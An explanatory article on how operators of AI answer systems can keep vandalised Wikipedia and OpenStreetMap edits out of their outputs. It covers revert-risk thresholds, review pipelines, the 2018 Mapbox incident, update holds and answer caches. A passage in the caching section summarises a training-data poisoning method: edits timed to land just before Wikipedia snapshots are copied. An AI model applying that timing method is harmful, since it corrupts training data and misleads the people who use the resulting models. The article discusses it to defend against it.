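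Commercial demand helped bring the new model into use. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* shows that Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data services to companies, asked for it in time for a Wikidata product due in January 2026. In July 2026, Wikimedia began publishing the model's scores as a live public stream, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. At first, 95 percent of requests took about two seconds or less. Enterprise later complained that responses had slowed, and engineers added capacity in August.

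## Checking source changes before they are used

When an editor saves a revision, an operator's system can keep answering from the version it already has while software or a person checks the change. This check takes place at ingestion, before the new text reaches the index.

The software first compares the new revision with the last version the operator accepted and lists the differences. For the museum, these might be a new ticket price and an opening year changed from 1962 to 1926. The software then scores each difference, using whatever evidence it has about the edit and its author. Finally, it accepts the change, rejects it, or quarantines it, which keeps it out of use until someone has reviewed it. If the new opening year is rejected or quarantined, users still get 1962 from the last accepted version.

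Comparing each new revision with the last accepted version catches errors that a comparison with the previous revision can miss. For example, a vandal might change a year from 1962 to 1926, and another editor might fix a comma ten minutes later. Wikimedia's Revert Risk model compares each revision only with the one before it, so the comma fix gets a low score even though the page still reads 1926. An operator that looked only at the latest score would reject the first revision but accept the error with the second. A comparison with the last accepted version would show the changed year again. It also saves work when a volunteer has already restored 1962, because there is no difference left to review.

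Quarantine also delays true changes. If the museum appoints a new director, the system will keep naming the old one until a reviewer reaches that change. Operators therefore have to keep the queue short enough for reviewers to clear.

### The signals Wikimedia sends with each revision

Wikimedia Enterprise, the service that sells Wikimedia data to companies, attaches "credibility signals" to every revision it delivers. The best known is the revert risk score, which estimates the probability that an edit will be reverted. A sample record in Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* gives a probability of about 0.74 and a separate yes-or-no prediction of "true". Wikimedia Enterprise suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take the latest edit or "wait for the next revision". The next revision may still contain the doubtful text,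 as the comma fix shows, so an operator that waits must also check that the text has gone.

The "noindex" signal tells search engines to leave an article out of their results. Wikipedia applies it to articles less than 90 days old that no patroller has reviewed. It helps against invented articles, which the Revert Risk team left out of its training data. However, it lapses after 90 days even if no one has reviewed the article, so it would not affect a hoax that had already survived for years.

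Maintenance tags are counts of the warning notices editors have placed in an article, such as "citation needed" or a request to update old information. Wikimedia Enterprise introduced these counts for English Wikipedia only. An editor who doubts that the museum opened in 1926 but doesn't know the right year might add a notice, raising the count from zero to one. The notice comes after the bad edit, so it helps only an operator that hasn't yet used the revision or is willing to recheck it.

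Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Data Dictionary* lists many more signals, including the editor's experience, any protection on the page, a flag for breaking news and the number of editors watching the page. Some language editions have a system for approving revisions, and the record shows whether the community has marked a revision as stable. According to the dictionary, this mark is typically a good sign, but its absence doesn't mean the article has been vandalised.

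Wikimedia Enterprise tells customers that these signals are not judgements about accuracy or truth. In a sample record for the 2024 Summer Olympics article, an editor with 1,632 edits was trying to simplify one cell of the infobox. The model gave the revision a revert risk of 0.72, and an operator that relied on the yes-or-no prediction would have rejected what looks like routine tidying.

An editor's experience doesn't guarantee that a change is sound. Wikimedia Enterprise's *New API Features April 2023* (2023) describes advanced editing rights as typically a sign that others trust the editor, but a hijacked account keeps those rights. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, a single revision can't signal much trust, even if it comes from the most trusted editor, and trust grows only over several revisions by different people.

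According to the data dictionary, Wikimedia Enterprise leaves out a field when it doesn't apply or when its value is zero or false. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, a 2026 plan to add revert risk to Wikidata records, describes a third reason a score may be missing. If the scoring service doesn't answer before a deadline, the record goes out without a score. Software that reads a missing score as zero would then treat an unchecked edit as very safe.

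An operator could combine the signals in a rule like this invented one, which the software applies in order:

1. If the record has no revert risk score, quarantine the revision and request the score again.
2. If "noindex" is true, quarantine the article.
3. If any revision since the last accepted version scored 0.95 or higher, and its text is still on the page, reject that text.
4. If a date, name or number that had stood for a year is different, quarantine that change whatever its score.
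5. If the score is 0.7 or higher and fewer than 30 editors watch the page, quarantine the revision.
6. Otherwise, accept it.

The Olympics edit would pass if it changed no numbers, because 527 editors were watching that article and would probably notice a mistake. The museum's wrong year might get a low score, but the fourth check would still catch it. That check would also stop every correction to an old date, so reviewers would need to look at the edits it stops.

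### What a threshold of 0.95 catches

A filter's *precision* is the share of flagged edits that were bad, and its *recall* is the share of bad edits that it flagged. The US election data on the task page that XiaoXiao-WMF opened are enough to calculate both, if "bad" means that editors later reverted the edit.

| | Reverted | Not reverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.95 or higher | 578 | 175 | 753 |
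| Scored below 0.95 | 12,945 | 128,840 | 141,785 |
| All revisions | 13,523 | 129,015 | 142,538 |

Editors reverted 578 of the 753 revisions that scored 0.95 or higher, a precision of 77 percent. Recall was about 4 percent, because editors reverted 13,523 revisions in total. An operator that rejected every revision at or above 0.95 would have turned away very few good edits, but would hardly have improved the quality of the edits it accepted. Editors reverted 9.1 percent of the revisions below the threshold, compared with 9.5 percent of all revisions.

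The 4 percent figure understates how well the filter stops vandalism, because many of the reverted edits it missed were not vandalism. According to a project description quoted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the model is meant to find revisions that editors might revert, whether made in good faith or to do damage. A mailing-list discussion preserved by The Mail Archive mentions spam, copyright violations and breaches of the rules on living people as other grounds for a revert.

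If Wikimedia's estimate that 2.5 percent of edits are vandalism held for the election articles, they would have received about 3,560 vandal edits. Even if all 578 reverted high-scoring edits were vandalism, the filter would have caught only about 16 percent of them. The true share could be higher, because administrators had protected many of these articles and vandals may have reached fewer of them. None of these figures measures how many false statements the filter caught, because nobody labelled the edits as true or false.

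### Why a lower threshold fills the review queue

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold and send more edits to reviewers. Wikimedia's figures give an idea of how much work this would add. For a patrolling tool, its engineers looked for the threshold in each language at which the model would wrongly flag 15 percent of the edits that editors had let stand. The Welsh row in this table comes from Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*, and the others come from Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*. The last two columns are calculated from the counts on those pages.

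| Wikipedia | Threshold | Edits flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.56 | 595,140 | 18% | 80% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 333,306 | 9% | 56% |
| Norwegian | 0.57 | 41,262 | 28% | 92% |
| Hindi | 0.88 | 12,717 | 36% | 57% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 18,808 | 14% | 30% |
| Welsh | 0.11 | 40,319 | 41% | 52% |

On German Wikipedia, the lower threshold catches four in five of the edits that editors reverted. It also flags more than a thousand edits a day, and editors had let more than four in five of those stand. Most of the flags are false alarms because good edits greatly outnumber bad ones. Editors reverted only 4 percent of the German edits in the sample, or about 135,000. Wrongly flagging 15 percent of the rest produces about 487,000 false alarms.

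The thresholds also differ widely between languages. An edit that scores 0.6 would be well inside the flagged group in Welsh but well outside it in Malay, so an operator that uses one threshold for every language will be strict in some and lax in others.

Published test results can hide this problem. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022) describes OVID, a program the researchers tested on equal numbers of good and bad changesets (a changeset is everything one contributor edits in one session). At one setting, OVID had 80 percent precision and 83 percent recall, which means it wrongly flagged about 21 percent of the good changesets.

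Vandalism is far rarer among real map edits than in that test set. *Validating every change* (2018), a presentation by the map supplier Mapbox, put OpenStreetMap's traffic at 30,000 changesets a day, 0.2 percent of them vandalism. At those rates, OVID would catch about 50 of the day's 60 bad changesets and wrongly flag about 6,200 good ones. At its strictest reported setting, which had 97 percent precision and 20 percent recall in the test, it would catch 12 and wrongly flag about 185. The OVID paper suggests that a high-precision setting could block changes with no human involved, but if everyday good changesets resemble those in the test, most of the changes it blocked would be good.

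Wikimedia is cautious about automatic action for similar reasons. Its Automoderator software, which reverts edits without waiting for a person, raises any threshold below 0.95 to 0.95, according to a specification on Wikimedia Phabricator. Trokhymovych and colleagues accept low recall in their work on the Wikipedia model in return for high precision, so that patrollers use their time efficiently.

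An AI operator can reasonably tolerate more false alarms than Automoderator can, as long as a person doesn't need to look at each one. If the operator wrongly rejects an edit, its system keeps an older version of the page for a while, which does little harm if the fact rarely changes. A wrong revert by Automoderator discards a volunteer's work, and the volunteer may leave.

In their Wikidata study, Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on automated detection and note that bad actors could use the public code and data to design edits that get past the model. An operator that uses a public score as its only check is vulnerable to the same kind of edits.

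### Facebook's map pipeline

Facebook faced the same problem with maps. Its apps used a local copy of OpenStreetMap, which was receiving up to 5 million changes a day. *MaRS*, a 2019 engineering account from Facebook, describes how the company screened these changes. The company would tolerate a copy some days out of date but would not knowingly show wrong data.

To update its copy of the map, Facebook compared it with the current version in a single step and split the differences into small groups, which it called logical changesets. Without the split, Facebook would have had to accept or refuse one enormous set of differences as a whole. It also considered processing every edit in sequence, but that would have meant reviewing changes that someone had later undone, which the single comparison leaves out.

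The software groups edits by following connections on the map. For example, if a contributor moves a junction where two roads meet, accepting the change for only one road would leave them disconnected, so the changes to both roads go into the same group. An unrelated edit to a third road goes into a different group. Reviewers can accept or reject each group separately and in any order, and the shapes on the map remain valid. A bad edit in one town therefore doesn't delay good edits in the next.

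A program called MaRS then judges each changed feature, such as a road or a building, before people see it. It combines several rules, and a feature has to satisfy all of them. The main ones are:

- **Shape:** has the line of a road changed enough to need a review?
- **History:** how complex is the change, and what is the record of the submission behind it?
- **Satellite images:** is there a visible road where someone has drawn a new one?
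- **Labels:** does a new name contain profanity, or does a new description significantly alter what the feature is?

MaRS automatically accepts a group if it approves every feature in the group, and rejects the whole group if it rejects any feature. People review the rest. The checks are looser for changes that have stood in OpenStreetMap for a long time, such as a year, which makes sense because volunteers have had that long to object. Reviewers are more likely to spot-check these changes later.

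Facebook reported that MaRS approved about 1.6 billion of 1.8 billion changed features, or close to 90 percent. But only about 75 million of the changed features, or 4 percent, belonged to fully approved groups and entered the new version of the map. One doubtful feature can hold up its whole group, which may explain part of the gap. Facebook gave no error rate, so it's unclear how many of the 1.6 billion approved features contained bad edits.

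The same method could work for text. The museum's new ticket price could be published while its new opening year is held for review. But sentences can depend on each other, as roads do. If the vandal also wrote that the museum would celebrate its centenary in 2026, the operator would need to accept or reject that sentence together with the year. Related facts that update separately can contradict each other, as when Google's panel for Sam Altman gave a date of death above a description of him as a current chief executive.

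### The Mapbox incident of August 2018

On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York City and several of its landmarks with antisemitic and neo-Nazi phrases. Volunteers quickly reverted the edits and blocked the user, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox*. By then, however, the edits had entered Mapbox's review pipeline.

Mapbox's software flagged the user's edits on 16 August and quarantined them. In *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the company's own account, Gundersen explains that the review tool marked the new city label as significant because New York is a major feature. It added no warning about the wording, since the slur contained the word "Jew", which is common in legitimate labels. Reviewers blocked all of the user's other edits, but one of them approved the New York label by mistake, and the approval overrode the quarantine.

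The label appeared on the public map two weeks later, at 08:30 UTC on 30 August. Users of Snapchat, Foursquare and the bike-hire service Citi Bike saw it, because all three used Mapbox's maps. Mapbox said the label was visible for four hours, but that copies stored on users' devices might last longer. It fixed the map 57 minutes after a customer reported the problem. If the four hours ended with that fix, the slur had been live for about three hours before the report.

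Mapbox then locked its whole update pipeline while it audited the system, and suspended the tool it used for human reviews. The lock kept out any other bad edits that reviewers might have approved, but it also stopped every good update.

The software had worked as intended, and Gundersen blames a design that "allowed for a human to be a single point of failure". Such a mistake is unsurprising given the workload. Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes a day and blocked around 50 cases of vandalism, so reviewers mostly saw harmless edits. In its 2018 presentation, Mapbox reported more than 99 percent accuracy for selected cases and 1,000 to 2,000 flagged changes a day. Even if reviewers were right about 99 percent of the flagged changes, they would make 10 to 20 wrong decisions a day.

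According to the presentation, expert mappers also double-check each review. Either nobody double-checked the New York label or the second person missed it too. Gundersen promised redundant reviews and measures that give more weight to the effect on customers. An AI operator could require a second, independent approval only when a reviewer overrides a flag on something many people will see, such as a head of government's date of death. It could also group quarantined changes by author. A reviewer who saw the New York label beside the same user's other edits would have been much less likely to approve it.

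Mapbox could have caught the vandalism without a second reviewer by comparing the approved label with the current one in OpenStreetMap. New York's proper name had been restored there about six days before the reviewer approved the vandalized label and about 20 days before that label reached the public map. Facebook's method includes this check in each round because every new comparison uses the current state of OpenStreetMap, which no longer contains reverted edits.

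An operator should compare each approved change with the current source immediately before release, since the source can change between approval and publication. If the change is no longer in the source, the operator drops it. If the text has changed again, the new wording is screened again. The comparison could also shorten the screening queue, since Mapbox reported that OpenStreetMap volunteers fixed half of the issues.

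This wouldn't stop an error that is still in the source, like the word that stayed in the California Republicans' article for a week. A delay gives volunteers time to remove such errors, but the operator benefits only if it checks the source again afterwards. Mapbox's pipeline held the New York label for two weeks after the approval and then published it anyway.

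## Update delays and cache lifetimes

Even an operator that screens nothing decides how often its system reads the source, how long it waits before using a new revision, and how long it caches a finished answer. Each choice affects how long users see a false statement, and the effects of the simpler ones are easy to calculate.

### Refresh intervals

Suppose a system reloads a source page at a regular interval P, and a false edit appears at a random point in that interval and stays up for a time L. If L is shorter than P, the chance that the system copies the error is L/P. If L is equal to or longer than P, the system is certain to copy it.

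Each reload that catches the false text keeps it on show until the next reload, a time P later. On average L/P reloads catch it, so the average exposure is L/P × P, which is just L. The refresh interval cancels out. The false edit to Sam Altman's article, which lasted 42 minutes by Kolbe and colleagues' count, gives these figures:

| Refresh interval | Chance of copying the edit | Exposure if copied | Average exposure |
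|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 40 or 45 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1 hour | 70% | 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.9% | 1 day | 42 minutes |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 1 week | 42 minutes |

Given 1,000 edits like this one, a system that reloads daily would copy about 29 and show each for a day, or about 700 hours in all. A system that reloads every five minutes would copy all 1,000 and show each for about 42 minutes, which is also about 700 hours.

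The two systems have the same total exposure, but the daily system has fewer and longer incidents, so staff have time to intervene. If they remove a copied error after two hours, the daily system's average exposure falls from 42 minutes to 3.5 minutes. This doesn't help the five-minute system, because Wikipedia's volunteers have already fixed the page by then. But daily reloading delays true updates by 12 hours on average, compared with two and a half minutes for the five-minute system.

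The formula also gives a rough estimate of how likely Google was to pick up the edit. If its panel for Altman reloaded on a fixed cycle and picked up the edit once, the known times imply a cycle of between 2 hours 7 minutes and 6 hours 20 minutes, which gives a 42-minute edit an 11 to 33 percent chance of being picked up. The cycle could be longer if staff hurried the correction, as they did in 2018. Google's help page gives no interval and says only that panels update automatically as information on the web changes. An essay by Wikipedia editors warns that correcting an article doesn't automatically update Google's panel, since Wikipedia is only one of its sources.

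Some copied errors last far longer. According to *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, vandalism that stood for six minutes on 20 February 2022 was still appearing on DuckDuckGo and Qwant on 4 March. Bing and Google seemed unaffected. A system on a fixed cycle of 12 days or more would have at most a 1 in 2,880 chance of catching a six-minute edit, so the two search engines probably didn't both catch it independently. They may have shared a copy. Or their software may reload a page soon after it changes and then not again for weeks, in which case that estimate doesn't apply.

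The formula also fails if an attacker knows when the reload will happen. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows this for the full copies of English Wikipedia that Wikimedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software takes nearly a day to copy the articles, in a fixed order and at a steady speed. An attacker can therefore look up how long the previous run took to reach a given article and add that time to the new start time. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copying, on average, and about 32 percent of reverts took longer than an hour.

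"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines malicious Wikipedia edits timed to land just before a page is copied into a snapshot. It estimates that at least 6.5 percent of them would end up in the snapshot, allowing for edits made too early or too late. An edit made at a random moment and reverted after 42 minutes would have about a 0.2 percent chance. Other language editions were more vulnerable than the English one. The paper is about training data, but a chatbot that reloads its sources at the same time every night has the same weakness. Its operator can make the reloads harder to predict by varying their times.

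### When a hoax drives searches

Two systems with the same average exposure can give very different numbers of false answers, because people don't ask questions at a steady rate. News that a famous person has died makes people look that person up. According to onyxdigital, volunteers removed a false report of the comedian Sinbad's death from Wikipedia after about 72 minutes in 2007, but the report still became international news. In Altman's case, the screenshot that tbreak says "spread quickly" appeared two hours after Wikipedia was corrected. Anyone who then searched for Altman to check may have seen the same false date.

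Suppose people normally ask about someone 100 times an hour, but rumours raise the rate to 10,000 an hour for six hours, starting two hours after a 42-minute hoax begins. A system that updates every five minutes corrects itself before the surge and gives about 70 false answers. A system that updates daily has only a 2.9 percent chance of copying the hoax, but if it does, it repeats the hoax throughout the surge and gives about 61,800 false answers. The daily system therefore gives about 1,800 false answers on average, more than 25 times as many as the five-minute system.

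An earlier surge would affect the fast system too. If people were already asking 10,000 times an hour while the false edit was live, the fast system would give about 7,000 false answers. For famous people, an operator should therefore weight exposure by the number of questions it expects, though a surge also brings complaints that may lead staff to fix the error sooner.

### Holding new revisions

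With a hold, the system waits for a time D before it uses a new revision. If volunteers remove the false text during the wait, users never see it. Otherwise, users see it from the end of the wait until volunteers remove it. If the false text stays in the source for a time L, users are therefore exposed to it for max(L − D, 0).

Delaying new text only works if the system applies removals at once. An operator that reads Wikipedia as it stood an hour ago delays the corrections along with the errors, so its users would see the false text about Altman for the same 42 minutes, an hour later. Facebook made a similar objection to running a couple of weeks behind OpenStreetMap. It argued that the delay would postpone the problem without guaranteeing that anyone catches the bad data, and would leave more changes to work through later. At up to 5 million changes a day, a two-week delay could leave 70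 million changes to work through.

The system can spot a removal by comparing the current page with the last version it accepted, as it does when screening changes. The wait should run separately for each changed statement. If every new revision restarted the wait for the whole page, the system might never accept updates from a busy article like Altman's, which had 22 edits in one day.

An operator that reloads only once a day can get the same benefit by downloading the page twice, separated by the length of the hold, and accepting only changes that appear both times. An edit must then be live at both downloads to be copied, so the chance of copying it falls from L/P to (L − D)/P. For the median reverted edit on the US election articles, which lasted 1 hour 32 minutes, a one-hour gap would cut that chance from 6.4 percent to 2.2 percent. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*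 proposes a similar defence for Wikipedia's complete copies, holding each one for about a day and applying any reverts trusted editors make in that time.

The next table applies three holds to those articles' revert times, which come from XiaoXiao-WMF's task page. The last four columns show how long users would see the false text.

| Edits | Point in the distribution | No hold | 10-minute hold | 1-hour hold | 20-hour hold |
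|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reverted edits | First quartile | 7 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Median | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 22 min | 32 min | 0 |
| | Third quartile | 19 h 35 min | 19 h 25 min | 18 h 35 min | 0 |
| Revert risk of 0.95 or higher | First quartile | 32 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Median | 1 min 52 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Third quartile | 17 min | 7 min | 0 | 0 |

Wikimedia says volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes, so an update delay of that length would work well against blatant vandalism. But it would shorten exposure to the median reverted edit by only ten minutes. It would have cut exposure to the first Altman edit from 42 minutes to 32, whereas a one-hour delay would have prevented it entirely.

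A one-hour delay may work better across Wikipedia as a whole than on the election articles. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found that about 68 percent of reverts on English Wikipedia came within an hour, while on the election articles fewer than half did. The 68 percent is probably too high, because the researchers assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it, which understates how long some vandalism lasted.

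Even a 20-hour hold does little against the quarter of reverted edits that take longest to revert. The hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler stayed on Wikipedia from May to September 2005, so a 20-hour hold would have shortened several months of exposure by less than a day. If nobody ever reverts a false statement, a hold only delays it.

### The cost of waiting

A hold delays every true update by its full length and shortens exposure to a bad edit by at most that length. If 2.5 percent of edits are vandalism, as Wikimedia estimated in 2018, there are 39 other edits for each bad one. Each hour of exposure to vandalism that a hold prevents then adds at least 39 hours of total delay to other edits. On the election articles, the ratio of other edits to bad ones is about 9.5 to 1 if every reverted edit counts as bad.

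Many of those delays do no harm, because nobody asking when the museum opened cares about a late spelling correction. But a system that holds a real election result for 20 hours gives wrong answers all that time. It makes sense to set the hold according to the kind of fact, as in this invented schedule:

| Kind of change | Hold | What could end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Sports result or cancelled event | 10 minutes | The organiser's own announcement |
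| Ticket price or opening hours | 1 hour | The museum's own website |
| Opening year that has stood for years | 20 hours | A reviewer finds a reliable source |
| Death or criminal accusation | No automatic release | Independent confirmation |
| Higher maximum dose of a medicine | No automatic release | The medicines regulator's own notice |

The hold can be very short for confirmed news, because confirmation already guards against false reports, as waiting would. If several established news organisations report that a president has died, an AI system shouldn't keep calling that person the current president for 20 hours. A false report of death can cause distress and perhaps trouble with a bank, so until the news is confirmed, the system should keep the old answer or say that the report is unconfirmed.

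Onyxdigital proposes that any system displaying a date of death should first check at least one independent source, and should not show the date beside a job described in the present tense. The second rule would have stopped Google's panel for Altman. A news story based on the vandalised article is not an independent source, and a fabricated local news site contributed to a false answer from DuckDuckGo's answer tool in June 2026.

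An operator could hold edits that raise a medicine's maximum dose or delete a warning, since showing a vandal's change could injure someone. The operator could send new warnings straight to a reviewer, because delaying a genuine one, such as a warning about a contaminated batch, could also injure someone.

Some Wikipedias already hold new edits for review. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions that do this with software called FlaggedRevs. Readers normally see the latest approved revision. Edits by trusted users go straight through, and the rest wait for a reviewer. The system was very effective at keeping low-quality edits from readers. There was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts from taking part, but its effects on the number and quality of edits were moderate at most.

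An AI operator can use the reviewers' work by reading the approved revision where there is one. If its software requests the latest revision instead, it may retrieve unreviewed edits. When an operator delays updates on its own side, volunteers' edits still appear on Wikipedia at once, so the main objection to FlaggedRevs doesn't apply.

### How long to keep a stored copy

A cache lifetime is how long a system may reuse a stored copy before it must check for a newer one. Lifetimes add up when one store feeds another. If an index reloads daily and an answer cache keeps answers for a week, the last wrong answer can appear eight days after volunteers repair the source. For a question people ask constantly, average exposure is still L, for the same reason as before, but the rare failures last longer.

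Cached answers don't always expire. Some caches extend an entry's lifetime whenever someone uses it, so a popular false answer may never expire. Other caches set no time limit. *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves good answers from a large model so that a small, cheap model can reuse them. The system records when it saved each answer, but the paper describes no expiry. The researchers tested it on business exam questions, whose answers don't change, so the test couldn't reveal problems with outdated facts.

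Caches commonly give stable facts long lifetimes. *Cortex* (2025) presents a cache for AI agents in which a model scores each stored search result from 1 to 10 for how long it is likely to stay valid. The score affects the result's lifetime. A fact such as who painted the Mona Lisa would score 9 or 10.

This works well when the stored result is correct. But a museum's opening year is a stable fact, so a system that stored the vandalised "1926" would keep it for a long time. An operator could avoid this by also considering how long the statement has stood on the source. One simple rule is to reuse an answer for no longer than its supporting text had already survived. An answer based on a ten-minute-old edit would then expire after ten minutes, while one based on a five-year-old sentence could have the full lifetime.

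### Background checks and change notices

When a copy expires, the system can make the user wait while it fetches the page again, or it can show the old copy immediately and check for a new one in the background. Web engineers call the second method "stale-while-revalidate". With this method, if people ask a question every few seconds, only a few get the old answer after it expires.

The technique works much worse for subjects that people rarely ask about. Suppose an answer about the museum has a lifetime of one hour, the system may show it for another day while it checks for a newer one, and somebody asks every 20 hours. Each visitor gets the answer fetched for the previous one, so every answer is 20 hours old despite the one-hour lifetime. The operator needs to keep the extra period short, particularly for facts that could hurt someone if they are out of date.

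The source can also send a notice whenever a page changes. The system then marks its copies of that page for checking and doesn't have to reload millions of unchanged pages. With notices alone, the system copies every bad edit within seconds, so exposure is about L every time. Notices are more useful when combined with a hold, because the system receives notice of removals at once.

Notices can also get lost. If the system receives the notice of a bad edit but not the notice of its removal, it could show the error indefinitely, so it still needs an occasional full reload. With a weekly reload, a lost removal notice would add three and a half days of exposure on average. If one notice in a thousand were lost, the added exposure averaged over all bad edits would be about five minutes each.

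### FreshCache

FreshCache, a July 2026 cache for AI systems that search the open web, decides when to reuse an answer by estimating the risk that the answer is out of date (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026, *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*). It stores finished answers, lists of web addresses from earlier searches, and page contents.

FreshCache reuses a stored item only if the new question is similar enough to the old one and the estimated chance that the item is stale is within a set limit. The limit is 10 percent for answers, 20 percent for address lists and 35 percent for page contents. An item counts as stale if any page behind it has changed since FreshCache stored it.

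The basic version sorts questions into five classes and gives each a half-life, the time after which a page has a 50 percent chance of having changed. The estimated risk after a time t is 1 − 2^(−mt/h), where h is the half-life. The multiplier m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for address lists and 1 for page contents. Solving for t gives the longest time for which FreshCache can reuse each item:

| Class of question | Half-life | Answer | Address list | Page contents |
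|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless, such as history | 22 days | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 13.7 days |
| Slow, such as company policy | 16 days | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 9.9 days |
| Medium, such as news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Fast, such as prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Real-time, such as traffic | 30 seconds | Never | Never | Never |

When a question arrives, FreshCache takes these steps:

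1. If the question is real-time, it runs a new search and ignores the cache.
2. It looks for a similar earlier question about the same people or things, and reuses that answer if the risk is low enough.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a usable list of addresses, and searches the web if there is none.
4. For each address, it reuses the stored page if the risk allows. If not, it asks the website whether the page has changed, and downloads it again if necessary.
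5. A language model writes a new answer, and FreshCache stores it with the current time.

The last step treats an answer as new even when it comes from an old page. FreshCache can use a page it stored 13 days ago to produce an answer, which it may then reuse for another 2.2 days. Under the basic formula, a wrong opening year could therefore keep appearing for nearly 16 days after FreshCache copied it. Dating each answer by its oldest page would prevent this.

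The check in step 4 is also less useful than it sounds. The researchers sent such requests to 53 servers that nominally supported them. Only 11.3 percent replied that the page was unchanged, and most of the rest sent the whole page again.

To test FreshCache, the researchers collected 8,072 questions and reworded them to make 31,201. They downloaded the pages behind each question, then downloaded them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days, and counted a page as changed if its main text differed at all. They also trained a small neural network to estimate the risk from 25 details, including the item's age and how often the website changes. These are the main results at 24 hours:

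| System | Reused items that were stale | Searches avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Similar questions with fixed lifetimes | 14.9% | 72% |
| vCache, an earlier system | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM, an earlier system | 5.2% | 96% |
| FreshCache, basic version | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with the neural network | 0.1% | 97% |

Of the 396 page changes that a small language model assessed, it classified only 34.3 percent as making the stored answer wrong. The stale rate does not count stored answers returned for the wrong question. For example, FreshCache's similarity measure gave a score of 0.95 out of 1 when comparing a question about whom King Oedipus married with one about which Beatle produced *Life of Brian*, and the check on names failed to separate them.

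The 0.1 percent figure did not hold on other data. On EvolvingQA, a set of questions whose answers are known to have changed, the neural-network version reused answers for 15.6 percent of questions. Of those answers, 29.2 percent were wrong when a new search would have been right. On DailyQA, which covers subjects such as sport and finance, the neural-network version reused almost no answers, while the basic version reused answers for 25.1 percent of questions, and 16.3 percent of those were wrong. Mansoor and colleagues recommend the basic version for data unlike the training set.

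FreshCache checks only for change, so it doesn't handle a source that is fresh but false. If it stores "1926" while the museum's page is vandalised, the answer counts as fresh until a volunteer restores 1962. The stored answer then becomes stale by the paper's definition, but FreshCache doesn't detect the edit. It treats the answer as a recent one to a timeless question and may reuse it for 2.2 days unless the operator can delete answers by source.

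Conversely, if FreshCache stored "1962" before a vandal changed the page to "1926", reusing the stored answer protects users from the false edit. The benchmark would score this correct answer as a stale error because the page has changed. A version of FreshCache that detected every change immediately would replace 1962 with 1926 as soon as the vandal saved the page.

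## Detecting sudden changes in facts and answers

When a famous person dies, Wikipedia editors add a date of death and change "is" to "was", often before anyone has confirmed the news, while thousands of people look the person up. A death hoax starts the same way. *MJ no more* (Steiner, van Hooland and Summers, 2013) describes what happened in 2009 after a celebrity news site reported Michael Jackson's death. Editors repeatedly changed and reverted the article's tense and the date of death, and the resulting technical problems took Wikipedia down. Jackson had died, but for a while the article's history would have looked much like a fight over vandalism.

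The Media Manipulation Casebook describes a *breaking news event* as having an early period of confusion in which accurate reports and misinformation "may be indistinguishable". An operator that rejects every sudden report of a death will keep describing dead people as alive, but accepting every report will sometimes mean repeating a hoax. Operators can still identify changes that need a closer look by watching for bursts of edits, contradictions within a record, disagreement between sources, changed answers to test questions, and complaints from users.

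### Bursts of edits

Sam Altman's article received 22 edits on the day of the hoax, after only five earlier that month. Software that compared daily edits with the article's usual rate would have detected the increase.

Steiner and colleagues built an early burst detector, Wikipedia Live Monitor, which followed 42 language editions and pooled the edits to articles on the same subject. It reported possible breaking news when a subject had at least five edits from at least two editors, with the edits no more than 60 seconds apart and the latest made within the past 240 seconds. The researchers adjusted these thresholds until the program caught the major news of the day. When Pope Benedict XVI resigned in February 2013, the English and French articles together reached five edits at 11:01 UTC, two minutes after Reuters announced the news on Twitter.

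The same rule would not have caught the first Altman edit. Published timelines list nothing between the false edit and its removal 42 minutes later, so the burst seems to have come after a volunteer had found the problem. Google's panel was apparently wrong for at least two hours after that, so a burst alarm could still have helped by giving Google a reason to reread the page.

*Graph-Based Breaking News Detection on Wikipedia* (Freire, Manca and colleagues, 2016) measured how often this kind of rule is wrong. The rule required at least five editors within 30 minutes and ignored edits marked as minor. Over 17 days of English Wikipedia in October 2015, it flagged 73 events, of which 49 were real news and 24 (33 percent) were false alarms. Requiring fewer editors produced many more false alarms. The paper's own method, which looks for groups of pages that the same people are editing, found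 117 real events with a false alarm rate of 30 percent, but it needed a full day of edits before it could report anything.

These rates measure how well the software finds news. A burst caused by a death hoax would count as a false alarm in this test, although an AI operator wants to find such bursts.

How edits are spread among editors may help distinguish a news event from a quarrel. In a personal project to identify news pages, the programmer jtlaune found that the most useful clue was whether the page's title contained the current year. The second most useful was entropy, which measures how evenly an hour's edits were divided among editors. Ten edits by ten people have an entropy of 2.3, while ten edits split equally between a vandal and one volunteer have an entropy of 0.69. A hoax about someone as famous as Altman also attracts many editors, so entropy would probably work better on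 quieter pages.

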